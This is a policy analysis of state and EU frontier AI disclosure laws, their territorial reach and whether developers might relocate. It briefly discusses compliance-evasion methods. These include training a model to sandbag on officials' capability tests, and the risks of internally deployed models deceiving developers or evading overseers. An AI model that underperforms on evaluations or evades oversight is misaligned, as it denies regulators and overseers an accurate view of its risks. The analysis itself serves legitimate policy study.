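The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred a limit on state governments from this power, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and its laws may not burden interstate trade far more than their local benefits justify.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens below a minimum size. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers argued that the ban was unconstitutional because in practice it controlled farming in other states. They did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers.

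All nine justices declined to strike the law down on that ground alone. By five votes to four, the Court also rejected the producers' claim that the burden on trade clearly outweighed the benefit to Californians. The justices in the majority gave different reasons, and most of the Court kept that balancing test for future cases.

A disclosure law tied to sales looks easier to defend than the pork law. It requires a company to describe its product without requiring changes to how it is made, and it treats developers in Texas and San Francisco alike. Kevin Frazier's argument to Congress that states should not control how companies train models is stronger against a rule that changes training than against a disclosure rule. A challenger would still have to show that producing a few documents a year is a heavy burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

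SB 53's weak point is that it has no territorial clause. *Ross* left in place older decisions against state laws that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. A developer without Californian customers could argue that SB 53, as written, regulates such transactions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that New York's express territorial limit could help its law survive a similar challenge.

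New York's law has a different weakness because it favours local institutions. It exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" doing academic research, and Empire AI, a research partnership between the state's public and private institutions. A university in Massachusetts gets no exemption. Such favouritism is what the dormant Commerce Clause most clearly forbids, but this matters little here because no university is known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The bill also provides that if a court struck down one part of the law, the rest would survive.

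A court could uphold SB 53 by limiting it to activity in California. But that would make leaving the state more attractive, because the law's duties on development would then depend on where that work is done.

### Whether one market's rules spread

A government may influence a foreign company that it cannot compel. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers met California's standard to keep selling there. Once they had paid to meet it, they had less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere, and could gain if it applied to competitors that had not yet paid.

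Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied a similar idea to the EU and called it the "Brussels effect". She argues that a jurisdiction's rules spread through companies' own choices when five conditions hold. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to set strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different places.

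Disclosure rules meet these conditions unevenly. The EU's market is large enough to matter to any American developer that sells worldwide, but a Chinese developer that earns nearly all its money at home would lose much less by leaving it. The EU has strong enforcement powers but little experience using them on AI models. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

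The EU's rules are the strictest in force, mainly because they cover more models and kinds of harm. They also apply based on where customers are, and a developer can't easily move its customers out of Europe. If rules applied only where training took place, a developer could avoid them by renting computers in another country.

The last condition depends on what a developer has to disclose. Anyone can read a safety framework on a company's website, but regulators in California can't see a confidential report to the AI Office, and the company can easily write that report for Europe alone. The tests behind the report are expensive, though, and the model is usually the same everywhere, so a company that tests thoroughly for the EU has little reason to do less for its other customers. The EU's rules are therefore more likely to spread testing than reporting to other countries. A developer can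 also delay or avoid following the EU's rules by releasing a model in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all.

CSIS concludes that American and European rules evolved together and that the EU probably did not export its model, so the history so far does not look much like a Brussels effect. Biden's 2023 executive order was the first internationally influential document on frontier AI. Its computing threshold became the reference point for most state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on the same problem at about the same time.

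Some of the same people were also involved in both the California and EU efforts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the group that wrote the EU Code of Practice's measures on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of the Code's transparency group and a co-author of the California report that preceded SB 53. Largely the same companies advised lawmakers in both places, and CSIS names Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

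The state laws fit Vogel's account better. According to Cooley, New York copied its definition of catastrophic risk and its framework requirements from California. OpenAI, which already has to follow California's law, now wants Congress to impose similar duties nationally.

This history is a poor guide to how Chinese developers will respond. The laws converged partly because companies helped write them, and CSIS names no Chinese company among those that did.

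### Ways to avoid the rules without leaving

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for ways companies could follow the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. They included only methods that were legal and would save a company money. They found little evidence that companies were already using these methods, so most of their examples are predictions based on how companies have responded to other laws.

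Some methods would take a company outside the Act altogether. A company could run its AI outside the EU and have an employee who is also outside the EU read the results and make the decision that affects a European. It could then argue that nobody had used the AI's output in the EU. It could make the same argument if ordinary software turned several AI outputs into a single label before sending it to Europe. The Act's drafters expected something like this, and an introductory passage extends the rules to foreign companies that intend their AI's output to be used in the EU.

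These methods are of little use to a frontier developer that sells access to its model, because its customers receive the output directly. Putting its servers abroad might not help either. When Illinois residents sued Google under a state law on biometric data, Google argued that the relevant activity took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois internet addresses.

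Companies could also use the Act's exemptions to avoid its rules. A company could label commercial work as scientific research, much as Japan once killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling rules. It could also call a model open-source while withholding important parts or attaching a restrictive licence. Yew and colleagues criticize the Act for not clearly defining an open-source licence. The European Commission has since narrowed this gap with guidance that limits the exemption to models that are not monetised and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The guidance is not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it.

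The methods most relevant to disclosure involve the 10^25 threshold. A developer can use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to produce a capable model with less training computation. It can spread training across many computers to make the total computation hard to measure. It might also train a model to do badly on officials' capability tests, much as Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests, but it would risk a fine for misleading the Commission.

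Companies will use these methods more or less often depending on how much they would save. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems or models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, the first figure is trivial and the second could be as much as $170 million, so these estimates are a poor guide to what disclosure would cost a frontier developer.

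An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model. CSIS thinks this was probably a reaction to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Legislators later removed the provision. CSIS suggests they realized that developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models, which the provision would have missed.

### A Chinese developer that sells a hosted service

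A Chinese company that runs a chatbot or sells API access to Europeans has the same duties as an American one. It must appoint a representative, keep technical documents, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. If its model exceeds the EU's computing threshold, it also has the duties for systemic risk. The state laws apply in full if the company exceeds both of their thresholds and serves customers in those states.

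The European Commission requires developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 to comply by August 2, 2027. DeepSeek therefore has until then to comply for R1, but it would have to comply immediately for a model it offered in the EU today.

European and American regulators can also act against a hosted service when its developer ignores them. The service needs a working website and a way to collect payment, and its phone app usually depends on the stores run by Apple and Google, which those regulators can reach.

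### A Chinese developer that only publishes open weights

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download also counts as offering it in the EU, even if the developer charges nothing. But if the model qualifies as open-source and poses no systemic risk, the developer does not need a European representative, so the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact about it. The developer is also exempt from most of the documentation duties, though it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer must appoint a representative and meet all the documentation duties.

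American state law has a similar gap. Publishing weights seems to count as deploying a model, since the definition in California's SB 53 includes making a model available for copying or modification. But the duties fall on the company that trained the model, so an American cloud company that sells access to an unmodified Chinese model is not its frontier developer. Californian businesses could then use a Chinese frontier model through an American supplier, and the only company with disclosure duties would be in China, possibly beyond the reach of Californian courts.

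The EU can do slightly more. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes responsible for the model. A company that merely adapts a model takes on this responsibility only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, that would mean more than 3 × 10^24, far more than most businesses would use to customize a model.

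Withdrawal is also much less effective against open weights. The Commission could ask the developer to stop distributing a model, and websites hosting the files might remove them, but people who had already downloaded copies could keep running and sharing them. This weakens a disclosure rule less than a ban, because a late report is still useful to the people running the model. But once the developer has released the weights, a government has lost its strongest means of making the developer write that report.

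### What happened when regulators acted

The clearest test so far involved privacy law. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient, and on January 30 it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. The order did not affect R1's weights, which anyone could still download.

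DeepSeek has cooperated in other cases. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator said the company had appointed a local representative and admitted paying too little attention to Korean law. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there and restored them in April after making changes. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

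These cases suggest that a Chinese developer will sometimes comply abroad to keep users, even after denying that a country's law applies to it. None involved safety disclosures, which could require a company to reveal more than a privacy notice or warning label does.

There is little public evidence that Chinese developers have met the newer duties. None was on the list of Code of Practice signatories that the Commission published in August 2025, although signing is voluntary and a company can comply in other ways. Zhipu signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary and international, in 2024. The Commission has not fully disclosed who received its August 2026 information requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese companies it contacted or whether they replied.

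California keeps developers' risk summaries confidential, and the available estimates from 2025 put Chinese models below the threshold of 10^26 operations anyway. It will be easier to see whether foreign developers comply in New York from January 2027, because the state must publish the names of the large developers that register. If a Chinese company with a model above the threshold serves customers there without registering, its absence from the list will be easy to see.

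## Models that are used only inside the company

Defenders of disclosure rules argue that moving is pointless because the rules apply to any company that sells in the market, wherever it is based. But a model used only inside the company has no customers, so a rule tied to sales may not apply until the model is released. The location of the company's staff and computers therefore matters more. Moving also costs less, because a company that takes only its internal work abroad can keep selling its other models at home, whereas one that leaves a market to avoid a sales rule loses its income there.

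Developers can use a model for months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by the MIT researchers Kwon and Casper (2026), explains why internal use can be riskier than a release. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model change the company's code or start training runs. Users, journalists and competitors find faults in a released model, but a regulator usually learns about an internal model only if the company reports it.

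### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so the law is not limited to released models. Besides the confidential summaries that large developers send the state every three months, it covers internal use in three ways:

- The part of the safety framework on internal use must address the risk that a model gets around its overseers.
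- The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally".
- A report of a critical safety incident must state whether internal use was involved.

New York and Illinois have similar provisions but differ from California on the schedule for the summaries. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. In New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree to it, according to Cooley and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

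These duties leave much to the company's judgment. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so it is unclear when experiments with a model become regulated use. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and then adjusts it daily through February. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. The next summary may mention the increase, but the state receives no test data to check it against.

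Illinois will have a partial check on internal use from 2028, when its yearly audits start. The auditors must assess a company's internal controls, according to DLA Piper (2026). Since the company's framework has to cover internal use, the auditors should see how the company handles it.

Location matters more for internal models than for released ones. A court might limit SB 53 to activity in California, and New York's law covers only models with some connection to New York. A company with customers in New York must therefore report on its internal use of the models it sells there, but probably not on a separate model that it trains and uses only in Texas. A company that left California could avoid the summaries for such a model in both states.

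### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model before release

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment, and lawyers have not settled whether the Act covers it. This is unclear because the Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which combine one or more models with the software and tools that let people use them. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market.

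Pistillo connects the two in this way:

1. A model needs tools, permissions and access to company data to be useful inside a lab, so the lab builds it into a system.
2. The lab puts that system into service when it makes it available to its staff in the EU.
3. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
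4. The developer therefore owes the duties that apply to models on the market, even though it has no customers for this one.

The weak point is the third step, because it relies on a recital, an explanatory passage that courts can use to interpret the Act's articles but not to override them. Opponents can also cite Recital 97 itself, which exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The recital then says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. That could cancel the exemption for these models, or it could mean only that their developers owe the duties once the models are on the market.

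Opponents can also rely on the Act's exemptions for research, one for work on a model before anyone puts it into service and another for models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the scientific exemption is narrow and draws on EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled experiments as scientific research and efforts to scale up production as product development. On that reading, a model that helps train a company's next commercial model would not be exempt. Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still used for scientific research.

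The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market under the EU AI Act if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A lab that answered customers' questions with an unreleased model would probably meet this test. A lab that used the model only to design a successor might not, because its current products would not depend on it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the Act applies to internal use. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that unreleased models are outside the Act.

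Even if Pistillo's argument succeeds, a lab could avoid the rules by using the model only outside the EU. If only staff in Texas use it, the lab has not put it into service in the EU. Pistillo also considers the Act's coverage of foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Under that provision, a lab that ran a model in Texas and sent the research results to colleagues in Paris might be covered. The lab could avoid this by not sending the results, but its Paris office would then have less work.

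### A lab that trains abroad for a year

Suppose a Californian lab with $20 billion in revenue already sells models in the United States and Europe. In January 2027 it finishes training a new model, A, in a country with no disclosure rules, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Staff there use A for a year to write code and run experiments, and nobody outside the company has access. With A's help, the lab trains a successor, B, using 2 × 10^26 operations. It begins selling B in California, New York, Illinois and the EU in January 2028. The table shows what each government would learn.

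| Regulator | During 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| California | About four confidential summaries covering A, if the law reaches use abroad; otherwise nothing about A | Public report on B by release day |
| New York | Nothing about A | Public report on B by release day; summaries of risks from the lab's own use of B |
| Illinois | Nothing about A, if its law also stops at the state's borders | As in New York, plus a yearly audit |
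| European Commission | Notice of B within two weeks of the lab learning that B will pass 10^25 operations; nothing about A unless EU staff use it or its output | Detailed report on B |
| US federal government | Whatever the lab volunteers | Whatever the lab volunteers |

No regulator is certain to hear about A. The state reports on B need not mention it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to requiring disclosure. According to Pistillo, a report under the Code must outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. If the lab still planned to use A, the Commission might learn about A a year after the lab started using it.

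If the lab had kept A in California, it would certainly have had to give the state the summaries, and a report within 15 days if A had deceived its developers in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Going abroad therefore gives the lab a chance of avoiding about four summaries and any incident reports.

The gap would be larger if a foreign subsidiary trained model A. The Californian parent could then argue that SB 53's duties belong to the subsidiary, because the law defines a frontier developer as the "person" that trained the model. The law counts affiliates' revenue but does not expressly make a parent responsible for a subsidiary's models.

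The lab could also use A's outputs to train B with only 8 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 counts the computation used to train an existing model further, but it does not clearly count the computation used to train a separate model that produced training data. B would then fall below the states' threshold, and the lab would not have to report it to them. The EU would still require a report because its threshold is lower.

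### Possible remedies

A legislature could attach the duties to the company instead of the model, so that any company selling a frontier model in the state would have to report on all its frontier models, wherever it used them. California's wording already comes close to this, but New York would have to change its scope clause. Companies would probably argue in court that the state was regulating activity abroad. Officials could not easily inspect a foreign data centre, so they would have to trust the company's account.

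Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Kwon and Casper explain that it would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, even for unreleased models. But the government would have to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on releasing a model without complying would not affect a company that never released one.

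The government of the country where a model is kept may also prevent a foreign regulator from seeing it. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the Commission tried for weeks without success to get access to Mythos after Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, but that the agency still did not have it on July 1, after the US government had imposed its export ban. Requiring a company to hand over a model could therefore put it in conflict with its own government, though requiring a short summary is less likely to.

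Look-back reporting would avoid most disputes about territory. When a developer released a model, it would have to describe any internal model that had helped to build it, how long staff had used that model, and what had gone wrong. In the example, the states would learn about A in January 2028. The duty would be hard to escape because it is tied to a sale, but the information would arrive after the riskiest period. The rule would not cover a company that never sold a successor. Legislators would also have to define "helped to build" carefully, since a developer's engineers may use several models to write code.

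Kwon and Casper mention a stronger penalty, restricting a company's releases until it shows it has followed the rules on internal use. That would strengthen look-back reporting, but it would also turn a disclosure mandate into something close to an approval rule.

Cloud companies could report large training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that these companies can often use billing and hardware data, without reading a customer's code, to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one and how much computation it has used. In the example, an American cloud company that rented computers to the lab abroad could tell the US government that someone had trained a model above the threshold, but not whether the lab had tested A for dangerous abilities.

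Some of the largest developers have their own data centres and would have to report on themselves. Another developer might divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations among three cloud companies, each of which would see only 4 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues also warn that the scheme could push AI work to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted it. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, included a first step towards such a scheme by requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs.

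### Whether the gap is a reason to move

The gap weakens the claim that developers gain nothing by leaving. A company may be able to escape the duties on internal-only models by moving, without losing any customers. But moving would save money only if the duties cost more than the move, and the present duties are cheap. Suppose a lab employed ten specialists at $500,000 a year each to work only on assessing and reporting internal use. They would cost $25 million over five years. If moving cost $200 million, the lab would lose $175 million by leaving.

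Companies may worry more about leaks than about salaries, because a summary could reveal what an unreleased model can do. The summaries are confidential, and SB 53 limits access to officials with a specific need to know. These protections reduce the risk but don't remove it, so a company that values secrecy very highly might still prefer to use its best models elsewhere.

The calculation would change if a law delayed internal use. A lab that spent $12 billion a year on research and lost the equivalent of a month's work waiting for approval would lose about $1 billion, five times the assumed cost of moving. The risk that developers will leave is therefore a much stronger objection to requiring permission for internal use than to requiring summaries, as the three states do.

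Moving its computers abroad might not be enough for a lab to avoid even those summaries. A researcher in San Francisco who logs in to a model in a foreign data centre is still using it in California, and an engineer in Manhattan who does the same is arguably operating it partly in New York. To be clearly outside both laws, a lab would have to move the people who use the model.

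## How hard it is to move frontier AI development

A frontier developer needs researchers, chips, power and capital, and some developers also want government contracts. Investors can fund a company almost anywhere, but researchers can refuse to move, and American companies need their government's permission to send advanced chips to some countries.

### Researchers

A company that moves can rent a new data centre, but its researchers may refuse to relocate. Those in California can join a competitor instead, often in the same city, because state law voids most non-compete agreements.

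Suppose a lab with 2,000 employees moves from San Francisco to Austin, and a fifth of them refuse to go. If relocating each of the other 1,600 costs $100,000 and replacing each of the 400 costs $1 million, the move costs $560 million. With these invented figures, a lab that saved $10 million a year in compliance costs would need 56 years to recover the money.

Changing a company's owner or headquarters is much easier than moving its AI development. Google, a Californian company, bought DeepMind in 2014, and more than ten years later Ritchie and colleagues still describe DeepMind as London-based.

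Many researchers in American labs have already changed countries once. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the research group MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. At the leading labs, up to 70 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. Some of these people might move again for the right job, but many came because the best-funded labs were in America. They also have more to fear from immigration and security rules than from disclosure rules. The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models applied to the company's own foreign engineers, which is a far stronger reason to open an office abroad than having to produce a quarterly summary of risks.

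### Chips and data centres

Developers rarely publish where they trained a given model, so the best guide to where training happens is the location of the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

Very few of the largest AI data centres are in states with disclosure laws. The five largest by power that Epoch AI tracks are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts. A Californian lab that wanted to train its models outside California would therefore have little equipment to move.

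Most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Renting makes it easier to leave, since a developer does not have to sell a data centre that may have cost billions. But it still has to find replacement chips, and CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, says that manufacturers cannot make enough to meet demand. A developer that gave up its American capacity might wait a long time for the same amount elsewhere. It would probably still be renting from an American company, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power.

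Building a new site takes time, but even the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Other countries are trying to attract very large AI data centers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced sites in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, about nineteen times the power of Colossus 2. Not all of these will belong to American companies, and some may never open. In the forecast, all countries outside the United States, China and Europe still have only about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. The best-known American project is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is to build the one-gigawatt site, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate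 it.

### Export controls

A developer that wanted to avoid US rules by training models in Abu Dhabi would still depend on the US government for access to advanced chips. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf states, among other countries. CNAS notes that the chip shortage gives Washington more leverage over who gets these chips.

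The US government has also tried to control where models go. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of many closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three state laws. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the government could restrict a model without such a rule. A lab that moved abroad might therefore be unable to take its best model with it if it had already trained that model in the United States.

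The controls are a weaker barrier to moving to an allied country. Epoch AI notes that they generally allow even Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, subject to checks on who the customers are and what they do with it. The controls are unlikely to stop an American lab from renting computers in Canada.

### Power, capital and government customers

Companies cannot move a power supply, so they build where they can get one. The Carnegie Endowment says that American projects progress faster than those in most other countries, but that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and local opposition are starting to slow them. Gulf states advertise their energy and capital to developers.

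State rules on electricity and land probably affect where data centres go much more than disclosure laws do. On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on new data centres, which was awaiting the governor's signature when Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote. They also report that Illinois and Ohio have paused tax incentives for data centres. Data centre capacity in Texas grew by 71 percent, against 36 percent worldwide, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*, though those figures cover large cloud data centres in general.

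Capital is the easiest input to move, because an investor in California can fund a lab in London or Toronto. But a company that moved would probably want to be near American investors. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the website *US vs China*, which cites Stanford's AI Index. Gulf money is an alternative but may be less dependable. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

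Government work gives a company a reason to stay in the United States, but not in any particular state. A company needs a security clearance to do classified work for the US government. To get one, it must be organized under American law, be located in the United States and have safeguards against foreign control. A lab that moved its headquarters abroad could lose that work.

### Another state or another country

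How much a move costs depends on what the company takes and how far it goes.

| Input | To another US state | To another country |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Some would resign | More would resign, and many would need visas |
| Chips | Largest sites are already outside California, New York and Illinois | Long wait for new capacity; licences for some countries |
| Power | Often easier to get than in California | Plentiful in the Gulf, scarce in much of Europe |
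| Capital | No obstacle | Small obstacle |
| Classified government work | No effect | At risk |

A company can therefore move just its headquarters and training to another state with little difficulty, but moving abroad is much harder. Either way, most of the state duties still apply if it keeps its American customers.

### Token sales after the 2017 securities ruling

In studies of other industries, the closest thing to a clear case of companies moving when rules change involves initial coin offerings, in which start-ups raised money by selling new digital tokens to the public. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the tokens sold by one such project, the DAO, were securities. Many other sellers then had reason to think that American securities law applied to them too.

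Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted monthly token sales in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. They compared the change in Europe after the ruling with the change elsewhere, so that the worldwide boom in token sales would not distort the result. Europe went from an average of 2.6 sales a month to 18.7, while the other regions went from an average of about 0.5 each to 2.7. The difference between the two increases, 13.9 sales a month, is their estimate of the shift towards Europe.

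That estimate probably overstates the shift. Europe already had more token sales than the average region, so a boom that multiplied sales everywhere by the same factor would have added more sales there. Monthly sales outside Europe grew about 5.4-fold. At that rate, Europe would have reached about 14 sales a month without any shift, so the shift would account for fewer than five extra sales a month. Europe's share of all token sales rose from 43 to 50 percent. Sharma and colleagues report that the shift remains statistically significant in models that allow for proportional growth.

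It is also unclear how many of the extra sales came from the United States. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on North America, they found a small increase rather than a fall. American sales might have grown faster without the ruling, but the study cannot show that. It mostly records where sellers registered their companies, which may not be where their staff worked. When the researchers left out six places popular with token sellers, including Switzerland, Malta and Gibraltar, the estimate fell from 13.9 to 5.7.

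A crypto token seller could move to Malta easily because registering a company there is easy and it had few staff and no factory to move. An AI developer can also set up a foreign company cheaply, but its researchers would still be in San Francisco.

### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU. An app developer with users in the EU could not avoid it by moving from Berlin to Tel Aviv.

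*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent. Developers withdrew apps, but they had little reason to move their offices, because apps disappeared at similar rates wherever the developer was based. In the following year, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent of those from each of six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan.

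The apps' disappearance is weak evidence of the law's effect. Google began removing outdated apps at about the same time, and the number of apps in Apple's store did not fall in the same way, according to a critique from the University of Oxford (2022). Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect.

Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps fell by about half in both stores, which makes that fall harder to explain away. They also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

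The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of usage. That fits a rule that costs each product roughly the same, because the least popular products cannot earn enough to cover the cost. Frontier models are among the most popular products. If a large developer behaved like the app makers, it might drop a minor product or delay a launch in Europe, but it would be unlikely to withdraw its main model.

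### Polluting industries

Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules push factories to countries with weaker ones. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) used data on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992 to test whether an industry's net imports rose when it had to spend more on controlling pollution, which would suggest that production was moving abroad.

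For the average industry they found no clear effect. Pollution control cost only about 1 percent as much as materials, so other costs may have mattered more. But the effects were much larger in industries that could move easily, which they measured by the cost of shipping products, the cost of buildings and how much companies gained from being close together. The response in the most mobile industries was about eight times as strong as in the least mobile. (The paper's text describes these effects as decreases in net imports, but its tables show increases.) When they tested all three measures together, only the cost of buildings still mattered.

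They did not find that industries with higher pollution costs were more likely to move. One reason is that heavy polluters, such as chemical plants and steel mills, tend to be expensive to relocate.

Other research also mostly finds that the effects are real but limited. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), the review that Abiri cites, found that the short-run harm to trade, jobs and factory location was strongest in polluting and energy-intensive industries, and small compared with general trends in production. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* finds that Europe's carbon market cut emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012 with no significant harm to the companies it covered. However, *Pollution Havens* (2022), a paper from Oxford's Smith School, lists four studies,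 all of which found that stricter American rules increased net imports.

### What predicts a move

These cases suggest that companies move when moving is cheap, when the rule depends on where they are, and when leaving saves a lot of money.

| Case | Cost of moving | What the rule depended on | Cost of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token sales | Low | Place of sale and buyers' location | High | Modest shift to Europe |
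| Apps | Low | Users' location | High for small apps | Fewer products, no sign of relocation |
| Mobile factories | Low | Factory's location | Usually low | Some production moved abroad |
| Immobile factories | High | Factory's location | Sometimes high | Little change |
| Frontier AI under the state laws | High for researchers, low for a headquarters | Mostly customers' location | Very low | Too early to tell |

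The cost of moving is the best-supported of the three. Frontier AI looks hard to move by the measure that mattered most to Ederington and colleagues, because its data centres are among the most expensive buildings in the world. But most developers rent their data centres, so the cloud companies bear most of that cost. The stronger reason to expect developers to stay is that they want to be near one another's researchers, but Ederington and colleagues found no clear evidence that this kind of clustering kept factories in place. Software researchers may behave differently from carpet mills, one of the most clustered industries in their data.

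Frontier AI scores low on the other two predictors. The rules mostly apply according to where a developer's customers are, though the developer's location still matters for models it uses only internally. The cost difference is also tiny. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If disclosure cost it $10 million a year, that would be 0.02 percent of that spending. Pollution control cost the average American manufacturer about 1 percent of what it spent on materials, and most manufacturers stayed.

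### Moving slowly, without an announcement

A company can also reduce its presence somewhere gradually, by keeping its San Francisco office and putting every new team in Austin or London.

The same can happen with computers, and quickly, because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total AI computing power grows at the same rate, today's chips will supply 40 percent of it in a year and 16 percent in two years. Suppose the American share of new capacity fell from 72 percent to 50 percent. The American share of all AI computing power would then fall to about 59 percent in a year and 54 percent in two, even if no American data centre closed. In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues warn that national shares "may change dramatically" for this reason.

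Researchers can detect a shift in where data centres are being built before the sites are finished. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which it estimates hold 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data to chart planned sites through 2030, but left out China because too little is known about its plans. Tracking data centres would be little help in measuring the effect of California's law, though, because developers were already building their largest sites in other states.

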